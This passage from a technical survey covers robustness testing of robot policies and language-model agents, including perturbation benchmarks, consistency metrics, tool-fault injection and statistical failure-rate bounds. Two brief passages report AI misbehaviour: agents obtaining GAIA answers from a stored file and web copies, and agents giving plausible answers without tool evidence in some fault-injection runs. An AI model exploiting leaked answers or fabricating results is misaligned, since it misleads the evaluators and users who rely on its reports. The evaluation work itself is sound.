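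Average performance across models can decline gradually even if individual models fail abruptly. Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to the instruction without changing the original wording. OpenVLA-OFT retained 0.5% of its success and another model 1.6%, while the other five retained about 60–73%. As the length of motion blur rose from 5 to 9 to 15 pixels, OpenVLA-OFT retained 60.5%, 28.6% and 2.2% of its success, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% throughout.

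The two benchmarks give different results for errors in the position that the arm reports for its hand. Cui and colleagues added errors of up to 50 mm and 8 degrees, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely changed, from 96.6% to 96.4%. Chen and colleagues added 10–50 mm and 5–15 degrees, and every model they tested, including OpenVLA-OFT, lost about half its success or more. The larger rotations may explain some of the difference. Where the error enters also matters. In Cui and colleagues' test, only the policy received the false position, while the motor controller still used the true one. When they put a 2 cm error into the controller's estimate, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 96% to 47%. However, Chen and colleagues describe their errors as changes to the policy's input, so this doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

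### Haze, blur and hidden objects

Before testers had policies like these, they asked the narrower question of whether a detector still finds the object in a damaged image. Koopman, Kane and Black cite a 2018 study of person detectors by Pezzementi and colleagues as evidence that slight haze or defocus can make perception software miss things. *Pushing the Limits of Unconstrained Face Detection* (2018) found that haze hurt face detectors more than rain or snow did. Such a comparison is hard to interpret if the hazy photographs show different scenes from the rainy ones. *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022) applied the one-factor principle to real images by pairing hazy and clear pictures and measuring smoke density on site.

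For robot policies, hiding part of the image was the most harmful of the 22 alterations in Chen and colleagues' study. With 10%, 20% or 40% of the picture covered, the seven models retained an average of 33% of their success. They retained an average of 46% under motion blur, with a range from 2% to 69%, and between 23% and 68% under defocus. *SimpleMemVLA* reports trouble with zoom blur, which overlays rescaled copies of the image and so shifts where objects appear to be. At the highest severity, the model's success under the three most harmful distortions fell to between 39% and 47%.

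These figures measure completed tasks, while a detector study counts missed objects. A policy can lose sight of a bowl for a few frames and still pick it up, or see the bowl perfectly and misjudge its distance.

### Several changes at once

Real conditions rarely change one at a time. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that success was consistently lower than it would be if the effects were independent. Suppose success falls from 97% to 60% when only the camera moves, and to 37% when only the arm's starting position changes. If the effects were independent, success with both changes would be 0.60 × 0.37 / 0.97, or about 23%.

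Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, looked at individual runs as well as averages. They tested 400 combinations of a task and a starting state under six changes, applied first one at a time and then all together. At medium strength, 13.5% of the combinations passed every separate test with OpenVLA-OFT but failed the joint one. Another 13.75% failed at least one separate test but passed the joint one. These opposite results nearly cancelled out in the overall success rate, although they affected more than a quarter of the combinations.

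The study's result for the model VLA-JEPA is weaker evidence of an interaction between changes than it appears. With mild changes, VLA-JEPA failed the joint test in 13% of cases, and three quarters of those cases had passed all six separate tests. But the study's figures imply that 88% of all cases had passed the separate tests. If joint failures were random, about 88% of them would be in such cases, more than the 75% observed. VLA-JEPA also makes random choices, so some results would change if the same test were repeated. The OpenVLA-OFT result is better evidence of a real interaction, because the study doesn't list that model among the three that make random choices.

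### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have closed part of the gap. *Leap-VLA* (2026), *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026) report LIBERO-Plus results comparable with OpenVLA-OFT's score on the final benchmark.

| Model | All changes | Camera | Arm's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2% | 77.2% | 68.4% |
| *Dynin-Robotics* | 73.0% | 59.8% | 48.2% |
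| *RoboSeed* | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose, so sensitivity to starting pose no longer seems inherent in such models. It acknowledges that its method alone doesn't solve changes of viewpoint. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses only about one point when the background changes but drops to 9.8% when the camera moves.

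A new goal in a familiar scene is harder still. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a general reasoning model that works through each movement in text before making it. Given a new task in a scene from its training, the model succeeded in 57.4% of runs, compared with 0.75% for π0.5 in an earlier result that the paper quotes. It does much worse than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks, at 74.4%, but its success rate falls less when the task changes. After further training in a second simulator, it succeeded in 60% of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never used. Nearly all the other results here come from simulation alone.

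### Memorising a fixed start

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can sometimes do well without using its sensors. If every training run begins in the same state and the simulator is deterministic, the controller can earn the reward by memorizing one sequence of actions, and tests that begin in that same state won't reveal that it ignores its sensors.

Random starting states directly expose a controller that has memorised a sequence of actions. Another way to expose it is to make the simulator occasionally repeat the previous action instead of the one the controller chose. Suppose a robot has memorised a route with five turns, and each action has a 25% chance of being replaced by a repeat. At each turn, the robot may go straight on instead, or turn twice. It has to avoid both errors at all five turns, so its chance of completing the route is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. A controller that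 checks its position can correct these errors by turning a step later or turning back, if it has room.

Failing these tests doesn't prove that a controller memorised its route, because small differences can also grow in a system that responds to its sensors. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they grow. Running a second controller that was trained from random starts helps, because if it succeeds, the task was not too hard.

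Reinforcement learning does not necessarily fix a policy's dependence on the arm's starting pose. Fei and colleagues tested RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training by reinforcement learning. When the starting pose changed, its success rate fell from 97.5% to 36.7%, almost exactly as far as OpenVLA-OFT's.

In a test similar to repeated actions, Chen and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of each model's movement commands with no movement. The models retained 70% of their success on average. Blindly replaying a memorised motion would have left the arm further and further from its target, so the models were probably using what they observed to correct their movements. Delaying every command by one to five steps harmed every model more, and they retained only 48% of their success on average.

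Random variation in tests helps reveal overfitting only if it covers what the system could have memorised. Koopman, Kane and Black note that changing the geometry of a traffic scene probably won't expose a classifier that has overfitted to how the objects in it look.

### Training runs and test runs

These scores vary by chance for two reasons. The same trained network may score differently when tested again, and training again from a different random seed produces a different network, which may be better or worse even on identical tests. Repeating the test many times on one network measures the first kind of variation very precisely but doesn't measure the second.

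Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026), in *MINERVA*, trained the same small policy with three seeds and tested each version 2,000 times. Average success ranged from 94.6% to 96.75%, with a standard deviation of 1.08 points. In 2,000 tests at that success rate, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.46 points, so most of the spread probably came from training. The spread was large enough to change which training method looked better. With one seed, a simpler method looked 1.7 points worse than the usual one, but over three seeds it was 0.34 points better.

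Most of the benchmark results above come from a single trained version of each model. Random variation between training runs could explain much of *ΔWAM*'s 2.1-point lead over π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, but it can't explain a drop from 97% to 37%.

### Did the policy never learn the task?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the large drops to memorisation. In their tests, a policy told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing still closed its gripper on the usual spot after they had removed the bottle. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of ten tasks with a blank instruction as with the normal one, but success fell almost to zero when they named a different target. Sendai and colleagues replaced the instruction with a task number from 1 to 40. A policy with only 0.54 million parameters,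 about 1/7,700 as many as π0.5, still completed 95.1% of LIBERO, so a high score there doesn't require understanding language. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audits five robot benchmarks for shortcuts, weak statistics and similar flaws, and LIBERO failed several of the checks.

Alternatively, the policy may have learned the task only for a limited range of conditions, and the test went outside that range. Zhou and colleagues report that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. The training demonstrations contained no such positions. Sendai and colleagues argue that a deployed robot usually has a fixed set of tasks, so it may not need to generalise. A policy that fails LIBERO-PRO may work well in a factory that bolts down the camera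 and marks where each part goes.

Success rates alone can't separate these explanations, because a wide gripper may catch a bowl that has moved 2 cm without adjusting its aim. A better test would move the bowl in small steps, starting within the range of positions in the training data, and record where the gripper closes each time. The tester then calculates

*b* = (change in the gripper's closing position) / (change in the bowl's position)

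If the bowl moves 4 cm and the point where the gripper closes shifts 3.8 cm in the same direction, *b* is 0.95 and the policy is locating the bowl. If that point shifts only 0.2 cm, *b* is 0.05 and the policy is returning to a memorised place. If *b* is near 1 for small shifts of the bowl but falls beyond a certain distance, that would mean the policy learned to find the bowl only within that range.

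A policy should move in much the same way when its instruction is reworded, and differently when the instruction is for a different task. A policy that passes only the rewording test may be ignoring the instruction. *Colosseum V2* (2026) includes both tests, along with tests that use random words or no instruction.

### Does varied training remove the weakness?

Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording and image noise, and extra objects on the table. This amounts to domain randomisation applied to recorded demonstrations. The resulting model had a success rate of 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 67.9% for a version trained on all the original LIBERO tasks. For camera changes, the rates were 92.8% and 55.6%, although the training angles were only 5 degrees away from the test angles.

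For changes in the arm's starting pose, which the training data left out, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The group made the data by replaying recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded, which helps explain the omission. A recorded movement still works under different light but usually misses if the arm starts somewhere else, so this method most easily varies factors that don't require a new movement.

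Cui and colleagues later tested the retrained model, which had practiced with different views from the main camera, on their own hardware changes. It did better than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when they turned the main camera (86.7% against 70.1%) or moved it (78.7% against 59.0%). On every factor unrelated to the main camera, the two models were within about two points of each other, including when the wrist camera shifted (72.3% against 73.0%). The varied training reduced the weakness it targeted without creating new ones, but it didn't reduce the others.

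Handling some variations may require a different policy design. When the camera's and arm's directions don't match, a policy that outputs small relative movements can drift further off course with each movement. X-VLA instead outputs the position the hand should reach, so later commands can correct earlier errors. This may be why it completed 96.8% of the tasks with this fault, compared with 97.6% without it. But when Cui and colleagues moved its main camera, it completed 29.5%.

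## How are language-model agents tested for brittleness?

A language-model agent receives observations and chooses actions, as a robot policy does, but nearly all of its observations and actions are text. The model reads the user's request and writes a call to a tool such as a flight database. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the reply to the text the model reads before its next step. Testers can therefore adapt the earlier methods largely by editing text. They make small changes by rewording the request, vary the conditions by reordering answer options or drawing new random seeds, and inject exceptional inputs by making tools fail, stall or return malformed replies.

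### Measuring sensitivity to wording

In an example from *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, sorts questions by what they ask about. Its answer changed when an article ("a", "an" or "the") was added to the description of one category. To measure this effect, the researchers have a model classify the same text under many wordings of the instruction and count how often it chooses each category.

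Their *sensitivity* is the entropy of those answers, divided by its largest possible value:

*S* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *C*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of wordings for which the model chose category *i*, and *C* is the number of categories. If the categories are person, place and thing, and the model answers "person" for eight of ten wordings of a question and "place" for the other two, then *S* = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2)/ln 3, or about 0.46. Ten identical answers would give 0, the best score. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to calculate *S*, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores 0.

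The group's other measure, *consistency*, compares two inputs that belong to the same category. Suppose question B also asks about a person, but the model answers "person" five times and "thing" five times. Consistency is 1 minus half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

1 − ½(|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5

A low value means rewording causes different mistakes on different questions. Errica and colleagues suggest that the problem may then be the model rather than the prompt.

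One study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral on five classification datasets, using 30 prompt wordings and as little randomness as the models allowed. On a set of 500 questions with a simple prompt, average sensitivity, which measures how much a model's answers vary with the wording, was 0.127 for Llama 3 and 0.223 for Mixtral. A model would score roughly the same as Llama 3 if two of the 30 wordings changed its answer to every question, or if its answers varied widely on only a few questions.

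More elaborate prompts had mixed effects. When the task was to judge whether one text follows from another, adding an example of each category cut Llama 3's sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.048 and raised its F1 score, a measure of correct classification, from 0.569 to 0.818. On a dataset with 14 categories, adding detailed category descriptions raised its sensitivity from 0.018 to 0.058 and lowered its F1 score from 0.948 to 0.740.

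### Ten prompts, reordered options and new seeds

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval, and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. It varied the prompt in ten ways, moved the right answer to each option letter in turn, and ran each question with five random seeds.

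Their *consistency rate* is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree, averaged over all questions. If a model answers B under eight prompts and C under two, the ten answers form 45 pairs. The eight Bs form 28 agreeing pairs and the two Cs form one, so the rate for that question is 29/45, or 64%. Errica and colleagues use the similar name *consistency* for a different measure, which compares answers to different questions.

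The table shows the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy, in percentage points, from the steadiest model to the least steady.

| What changed | MMLU-Pro | AGIEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.3–15.2 | 1.5–10.6 | 2–7.9 |
| Position of the right answer | 4–13.5 | 2–7.5, but 29.2 for one model | Not applicable |

Such gaps can change a comparison between models. Llama 3.1 405B beat the smaller Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro by one point (70.5% to 69.5%) with the answer options in one order, and by 12 points (75% to 63%) with them in another.

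Accuracy can also stay the same while the answers change. On a 100-question test, suppose one run gets questions 1 to 70 right and another gets questions 31 to 100 right. Both score 70%, but only 40 questions are right in both. Nalbandyan and colleagues found this instability when they changed only the seed. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B varied by 2.3 points, yet only 54.4% of its answer pairs agreed, and it answered just 37.9% of the questions the same way with all five seeds. Qwen2 7B, the smallest model tested, was the most consistent on both multiple-choice benchmarks despite its low accuracy.

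### Does the reworded request still ask for the same thing?

A rewording test is a form of metamorphic testing, because it checks whether two requests with the same meaning get the same answer. If the new wording changes the task, a different answer may be correct. Changing only the seed avoids this problem because the text stays the same. Reordering the answer options rarely causes it, except with options such as "both A and B".

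One of the ten prompts in *SCORE* sharply lowered every model's accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks, and the paper left it out of the analysis without explaining the drop. That prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter. This probably stopped the models from working through the question first, which makes the task harder. Some of the other prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and some didn't, which may also explain part of the remaining variation.

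Rewording can also make a task easier. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, researchers at Princeton University asked GPT-4o to write five casual versions of each request, with typos and abbreviations, and told it to keep all the original information. They automatically removed formatting errors and discarded versions shorter than ten characters, but neither step checks the meaning. One of their sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names France and Paris, which gives away two steps. Errica and colleagues also had language models reword their prompts and told the models to keep the meaning the same.

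In its stronger setting, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds distracting details and has the user correct the request partway through. Both happen in real use, but an agent that fails under these conditions isn't necessarily sensitive to wording.

A better check would be to ask people who haven't seen the original to list what each version requests, such as the date, the cabin class and the number of bags. The tester would then keep only the versions whose lists match what the original requests. Comparing models can also help show whether the wording or the model is at fault. The wording is suspect if every model does badly with it, as in *SCORE*, but if only one does, the model is the more likely cause.

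### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles refunds has to get the same kind of request right day after day. Researchers write *pass^k* for the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed, and *pass@k* for the chance that at least one does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k is *p*ᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 8, pass@k is almost 100%, but pass^k is 43%.

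With several tasks, the tester calculates *p*ᵏ for each one and then takes the average. Three agents with the same average success rate can get very different results:

| Agent | Average success | Chance that all eight attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on nine tenths of the tasks, and never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

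The average therefore doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. If the same tasks always fail, a company can assign them to a person, but it can't do that if any task might fail on any day.

The Princeton group measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. Its metric, *outcome consistency*, is (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the fraction of runs that succeed, averaged over all tasks. With five runs per task, five successes or five failures give 1, a four-to-one split gives 0.36, and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists 15 agents tested on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and reading files. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, and the most accurate, at 79.2%, both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

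Using five runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and its average score would be 0.2.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all end the same way. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first draft, reported scores of 30% to 75%. Under the earlier formula, these scores are the share of tasks with five identical outcomes, so they aren't comparable with the newer ones.

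### Has consistency risen as fast as average success?

The Princeton study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It tested them on GAIA's 165 questions and on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Accuracy rose steadily, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

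Outcome consistency alone shows a more uneven pattern. In the tracker's table, which combines the two benchmarks, an agent with 27.6% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, and one with 71.1% accuracy has only 0.71. But the four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, score between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if one run out of five had a different outcome on a fifth of the tasks, and all five runs agreed on the rest.

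Part of the rise in outcome consistency among the most accurate agents comes from how it is calculated. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on average can't have an outcome consistency below (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, while one that succeeds half the time can have 0. The formula also raises the minimum for very inaccurate agents, which is one reason the least accurate agent in the table has an outcome consistency of 0.80.

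The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on how one compares the two scales. Rabanser and his co-authors concede that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The group used only one agent program per benchmark, so the same models might score differently with another program. It also turned off the models' deliberate randomness where it could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. During an audit, the group found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a stored file and copies on websites, and it blocked these routes for the final version.

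### When tools fail

To test how an agent responds to faulty tools, testers use a program that intercepts the tools' replies and alters some of them, much as ASTAA altered messages between a robot's components. A dictionary-based test would supply values that a program can't handle, but a language model can read almost any text, so testers look at what the agent does after reading an altered reply.

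Suppose an agent searches for flights. If the tool returns an error message, the agent can try again or tell the user. If the tool returns an empty list, the agent may conclude that there are no flights. A wrong but plausible price is even harder to notice. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests such silent faults separately from timeouts, malformed replies and other faults that software can detect. It sets the fault rate per step, so longer tasks are more likely to encounter a fault. At a rate of 10%, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one.

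Two studies of tool faults seem to contradict each other. The Princeton group divided each agent's accuracy with injected faults by its accuracy without them. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Rewording the requests reduced accuracy more. The most accurate agent kept only 88% of its accuracy, which would be a drop from about 79% to 70%.

Few of the Princeton faults reached the agent. The test program selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, then retried each one up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that all three retries failed was 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2% of calls returned a fault. An agent that made ten calls had about a one-in-five chance of seeing any fault. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well with faults.

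In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents under much harsher conditions. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The group collected problem reports from 1,774 public MCP projects and used a language model to sort them by type and duration. They then injected faults in the same proportions. About 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed replies and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning that once they began, they recurred on every later call they applied to.

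One study ran 25 tasks with two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, three agent programs and three seeds, and used another language model to grade the results. Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. Most runs still finished, 95.6% of them with the smaller model and 91.1% with the larger, so checking only for crashes and hangs would have missed most of the damage. The larger model kept no greater share of its original score than the smaller one. The agent programs differed in how well they handled faults, which suggests that error handling matters more than model size, although two models from one family are too few to be sure.

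The fall in the score doesn't measure brittleness alone, because each task used a single tool server, and no agent can find a fact if a permanent fault disables its only source. AIProbe addressed this problem by checking whether a task had a solution. When a task has no solution, the best an agent can do is report the failure, which should be rated above making up an answer. The agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from its tools in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and in 21 of the 450 comparison runs without faults, so faults were not the main cause.

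Brief faults are probably more common in practice than in Iannillo and colleagues' test because, as they point out, people are more likely to report problems that persist. An agent could easily do well on the Princeton test, which mostly represents brief interruptions, and badly on theirs, which represents lasting breakdowns.

### When one agent's error becomes another's input

Some systems divide a task among several agents. One may look up facts, another may write a report from them, and a third may check the report. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent typically accepts a flawed message as a valid premise, whereas a human colleague might question it.

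How far errors spread depends on how often agents correct them. Suppose five agents work in sequence, and each makes an error 5% of the time when its input is right. If no agent corrects the errors it receives, the final output is wrong with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If each agent corrects half of them, the probability is about 9%.

A tester can measure the correction rate by fault injection, which means inserting an error into one agent's message, letting the others continue, and checking each later output for the error's effects. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses a related measurement on a chain of agents, each of which sees the original request and all earlier outputs. It scores every output for false statements and compares the scores of neighbouring agents to show where errors grow or shrink.

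In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how individual agents respond to errors, then use the results to predict how the whole system will behave. They tested this with three Qwen models and six ways of organising the agents. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical prediction, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. A developer could use such predictions to decide where to add a check.

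Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Spark to Fire* that a single inserted error can cause widespread failure in a group of collaborating agents. They added a software layer that tracks how claims pass from one message to the next and suppresses errors. The layer kept the inserted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

Adding agents to vote on an answer helps only if they make different mistakes. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in 2.8% of cases. If all three use the same model and fail on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. The Princeton researchers warn that language models often share training data and tend to fail in similar ways, so testing each agent alone can't show how much voting will help.

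## What can be concluded from a finished test campaign?

Suppose a tester runs a delivery robot 1,000 times and it fails 12 times. If the tester drew the runs at random from the operational profile, the robot will probably fail on roughly 1.2% of real deliveries. If a search algorithm chose the runs, the tester has found up to 12 faults but can't say how often customers will encounter them.

### Finding faults and estimating risk

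A tester looking for faults needs only one failure. If a robot drives into a glass door, the developer has something to fix, regardless of why the tester chose that test. To estimate risk, the tester also has to know how often robots encounter glass doors, which can't be determined from the number of failures.

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any input that makes the system break a requirement, finding the most likely such input, and estimating the overall probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, but finding it doesn't tell you the overall probability. If a robot's most likely failure happens once in a million trips, but 5,000 other failures each happen once in two million, the robot fails on about one trip in 400.

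The group also writes that a system counts as safe if a finite search finds no failure or if the estimated probability of failure is low enough. The first criterion is much weaker, because a poor search can miss failures. Koopman and Wagner recommend using some tests to check whether a vehicle works and others to try to disprove that it does.

### The bound from a clean record

If a tester draws *n* independent runs from the operational profile and none fails, the results support a failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* runs, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 such deliveries without a failure support a rate below one in 1,000, because a robot that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all.

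The true failure rate may be far below this upper bound. The bound rises to 4.6/*n* for 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, it rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two, so a tester who sees one failure needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the claim that 3,000 runs without a failure would have supported.

Koopman and Wagner applied the same reasoning to New York's taxis. The taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes causing death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe, a driverless fleet would need to drive 401.4 million miles without such a crash, a distance the whole taxi fleet would take about five months to cover. Koopman and Wagner call even this figure optimistic, because it assumes representative testing and independent crashes.

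### Where the bound breaks down

It usually isn't enough to take the hours that software has run without failing and look up the matching safety level in a standard, as some companies want to do. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains why.

The system has to stay the same throughout the campaign. If the 3,000 clean deliveries cover six software versions with 500 runs each, the bound for the latest version alone is 0.6%, not 0.1%. Developers may reasonably argue that the updates changed little, but they have to support that by analyzing the changes, not by citing the number of runs.

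The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 deliveries are 100 repeats of 30 routes, and the route decides whether the robot fails, the tester effectively has 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. Software can also carry state over from one run to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, to supply its random number generator, so even restarting the computer doesn't return it to a defined initial state. Software that resets completely after each use, such as some protection systems in nuclear power plants, comes much closer to meeting the independence requirement.

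The future inputs must also have the same profile as the past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the two distributions must be "not merely similar; but identical." For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the supplier's records contain no such inputs because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment happens to produce that combination once in 10,000 inputs, the software will fail at that rate, even after a billion clean inputs elsewhere.

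Test conditions almost never match real use exactly, but a tester can adjust the bound for a known difference. If no condition is more than *k* times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the tests, and the bound becomes 3*k*/*n*. Suppose rain made up 5% of the test deliveries and will make up 20% of real ones. Then *k* is 4, and 3,000 clean runs support a rate below 0.4%. No value of *k* covers the maintenance mode, because it never occurred in the records.

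A tester can't make this correction for a condition that nobody knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS. The program didn't need location data, and the programmers had tried to avoid relying on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Finally, the oracle has to catch every failure. If it catches only a random share *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). Crash detection caught 6% of the violations on the Fetch warehouse robot. With an oracle that weak, 3,000 clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.7%. If the oracle can't detect some kind of failure, no number of runs limits how often it occurs.

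### Correcting for a biased search

A tester who makes dangerous conditions more common than they are in use can still estimate a failure rate by importance sampling. Each failing run gets a weight:

*w* = (probability of the condition in use) / (probability of the condition in the tests)

The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the total number of runs, including those that passed.

Suppose low sun and a wet road occur together on one trip in 100,000, a probability of 0.00001, and the search draws this combination in half its runs. Each failure under those conditions has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If the search makes 1,000 runs and the car fails in all 500 that have the combination, the weights add up to 0.01, and the estimated failure rate is 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001. If the car fails in only 250 of them, the estimate is 0.000005. With 1,000 runs drawn from the operational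 profile, the tester would have had a 1% chance of seeing the combination at all.

This result relies on the simulator for the chance that the car fails when the sun is low and the road is wet, and on the tester's model of the world for how often those conditions occur together. If they really occur together on one trip in 10,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and further runs will only make the wrong figure look more precise without revealing the mistake. With 500 hits in 1,000 runs, the usual 95% interval is about 0.0000094 to 0.0000106, which allows for chance in the sampling but not for an error in the model.

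The estimate can also be badly wrong when the probabilities are right but the search rarely tries another dangerous condition. Suppose the car also fails whenever a lorry sheds its load, which happens on one trip in 10,000, and the search draws this condition only once on average in its 1,000 runs. There is a 37% chance that it never comes up and the estimate stays at 0.00001. If it comes up once, that failure has a weight of 0.1 and raises the estimate to 0.00011, which is the true value. A tester should be suspicious of an estimate that depends on one or two heavily weighted runs, and should mix in some runs from the ordinary profile. If a search keeps only its best failures and doesn't record how likely it was to try each run, the tester can't calculate the weights needed for the estimate.

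### Results from a simulator

All these calculations describe the simulated system, so their value depends on how well it matches the real one. A simulated car may crash only because its brakes are weaker than the real ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* warns that unrealistic acceleration rates and speed ranges can lead to wrong conclusions about how an autopilot copes in critical situations. A simulator will also miss any failure whose cause it leaves out, such as the hidden dependence on GPS that the jammer revealed.

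To check a simulator's results, testers repeat selected cases on a closed track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. They need to include some randomly chosen passes as well as failures. Repeating a failure can show whether it is a false alarm or a fault worth fixing, but only repeating passes can reveal failures that the simulator missed.

Suppose a simulated campaign has 100 failures and 9,900 passes, and the tester repeats 20 of each on the track. Twelve of the 20 failures happen again, and one of the 20 passes becomes a failure. The simulator and the track agree in 31 of 40 cases, or 78%, but the separate results for failures and passes matter more. If the samples are typical, about 60 of the simulated failures would happen again on the track, and about 495 of the passes would fail there. The second estimate is very uncertain because one failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate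 from 0.1% to 25%, which would mean between about a dozen and 2,500 hidden failures.

Track tests have their own run-to-run variation, so a failure that doesn't recur on the first attempt may still be real. They also can't fully reproduce human behavior, since a dummy doesn't hesitate or make eye contact.

Developers sometimes use simulation to study events that are too rare or dangerous to repeat. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about whether the software can avoid crashes caused by human mistakes, but they can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because every case began with a human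 crash.

### Does passing a hard test cover the easier ones?

Testers rarely have time to try everything, so many concentrate on hard cases and assume that a car that passes those will also pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls an autopilot *rational* if this assumption holds for it. Suppose a car waits safely at a junction because another car is three seconds away. A rational autopilot should also get through safely when the other car is five seconds away, whether it waits or goes. But another autopilot may start to cross at five seconds, pull out too slowly, and cause a collision. It passed the harder test by waiting, so that test didn't show whether it could cross safely.

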